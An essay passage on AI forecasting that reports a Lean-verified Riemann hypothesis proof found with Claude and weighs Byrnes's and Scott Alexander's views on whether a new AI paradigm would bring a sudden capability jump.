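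The Riemann hypothesis has been proved. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried to prove it and failed, although an unreleased research version did improve a longstanding result on a related problem. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four further machine checks, none of which found an error.

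Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a valuable idea can elude everyone for a very long time, and the proof did take 167 years to find. But Claude, which helped to find it, belongs to the existing paradigm. That weakens his reply to a different objection, that language models will discover the next paradigm themselves. In 2025, he expected them to remain helpful research tools, in the same category as Google or the programming library PyTorch, but it is hard to put Claude in that category now that it has helped with the proof.

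If AI researchers at a leading lab discover the new algorithm, a jump is less likely to come from a small outside group, but it could be larger because the lab can scale the method up immediately. Byrnes's second reply was that he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, since the dangerous AI arrives either way.

In February 2026, he also restated his claim that language models have a ceiling. He said he should never have predicted a "plateau", because a system can keep improving in some ways and still never match the brain in others. He supposed he would once have been surprised by how much language models can now do. But he still thinks they can't spend years building new concepts on other new concepts without fresh human data. A language model can hold a new idea in the text it is working on, but most of its knowledge is in its parameters, and he doesn't believe it can keep rewriting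 those with its own discoveries and get smarter.

In the summer, he added that mathematicians could quickly understand AI-generated results within their existing concepts, if they had the background. The Riemann proof is a harder test of that claim. Two days after its release, Rubinstein's guide to it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that the guide didn't prove. A few days later, a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines appeared. It is too early to say how many of the proof's ideas are new. The proof is also weaker evidence about running a company, because no computer can check a business decision the way Lean checks a proof.

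Byrnes expects a new paradigm to struggle for attention and money until it can do things that language models can't. As language models improve, fewer such things remain, so the new method would stay obscure for longer and be closer to superintelligence by the time people noticed it. This makes his short passage from obscurity to superintelligence more plausible. But the jump in the best available AI would be smaller, because the new method would be overtaking better AI. If language models kept improving at the 2025 pace, they gained about 1.8 OOMs between June 2025 and December 2026, so a brain-like system of a given ability would have a lead 1.8 OOMs smaller if it appeared today than if it had appeared in June 2025.

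### How much has to be new

Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), asks how new a paradigm human-level AI would need. He pictures AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks dating from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer from 2017 and long reasoning from 2024. He thinks any successor will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Even the sceptics usually question nothing older than the transformer. Yann LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may come from deep learning without being a language model, and the psychologist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

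The later a new method branches off from current ones, the more easily incumbents can adopt it. They could start from existing models if the successor keeps the transformer, but could reuse little besides the chips if it replaces the learning algorithm itself, as Byrnes expects.

Alexander estimates the waiting time with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. One version of the rule gives a chance of t/(t + x) that nothing replaces it in the next x years, so the chance of a replacement is 25% after t/3 years and 50% after t. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. Deep learning is sixteen, so for an advance of that size the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Each estimate rests on a single interval, so together they show little more than that a new paradigm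 needn't be decades away. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than these estimates because there are far more AI researchers than before.

He doesn't expect a jump. As long as language models keep improving with scale, he thinks leading labs won't risk pursuing an alternative. If the models stop improving, he expects the labs to spend a few confused months trying out existing proposals, after which progress will resume where it left off, at the same rate. He thinks the new method won't need long to scale up, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling, and the labs have already done that.

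But labs that can scale up quickly can also turn a large edge into a large jump. If the replacement has an edge of 5,000 when labs turn to it, one of them could complete a full-size training run in four months, and language models that had stopped improving would not narrow its lead. Progress would continue smoothly only if the replacement was barely better than language models when labs adopted it. In the past, people usually switched that early, but labs that ignore alternatives until language models fail would switch later, and by then a small group could have spent years improving the method.
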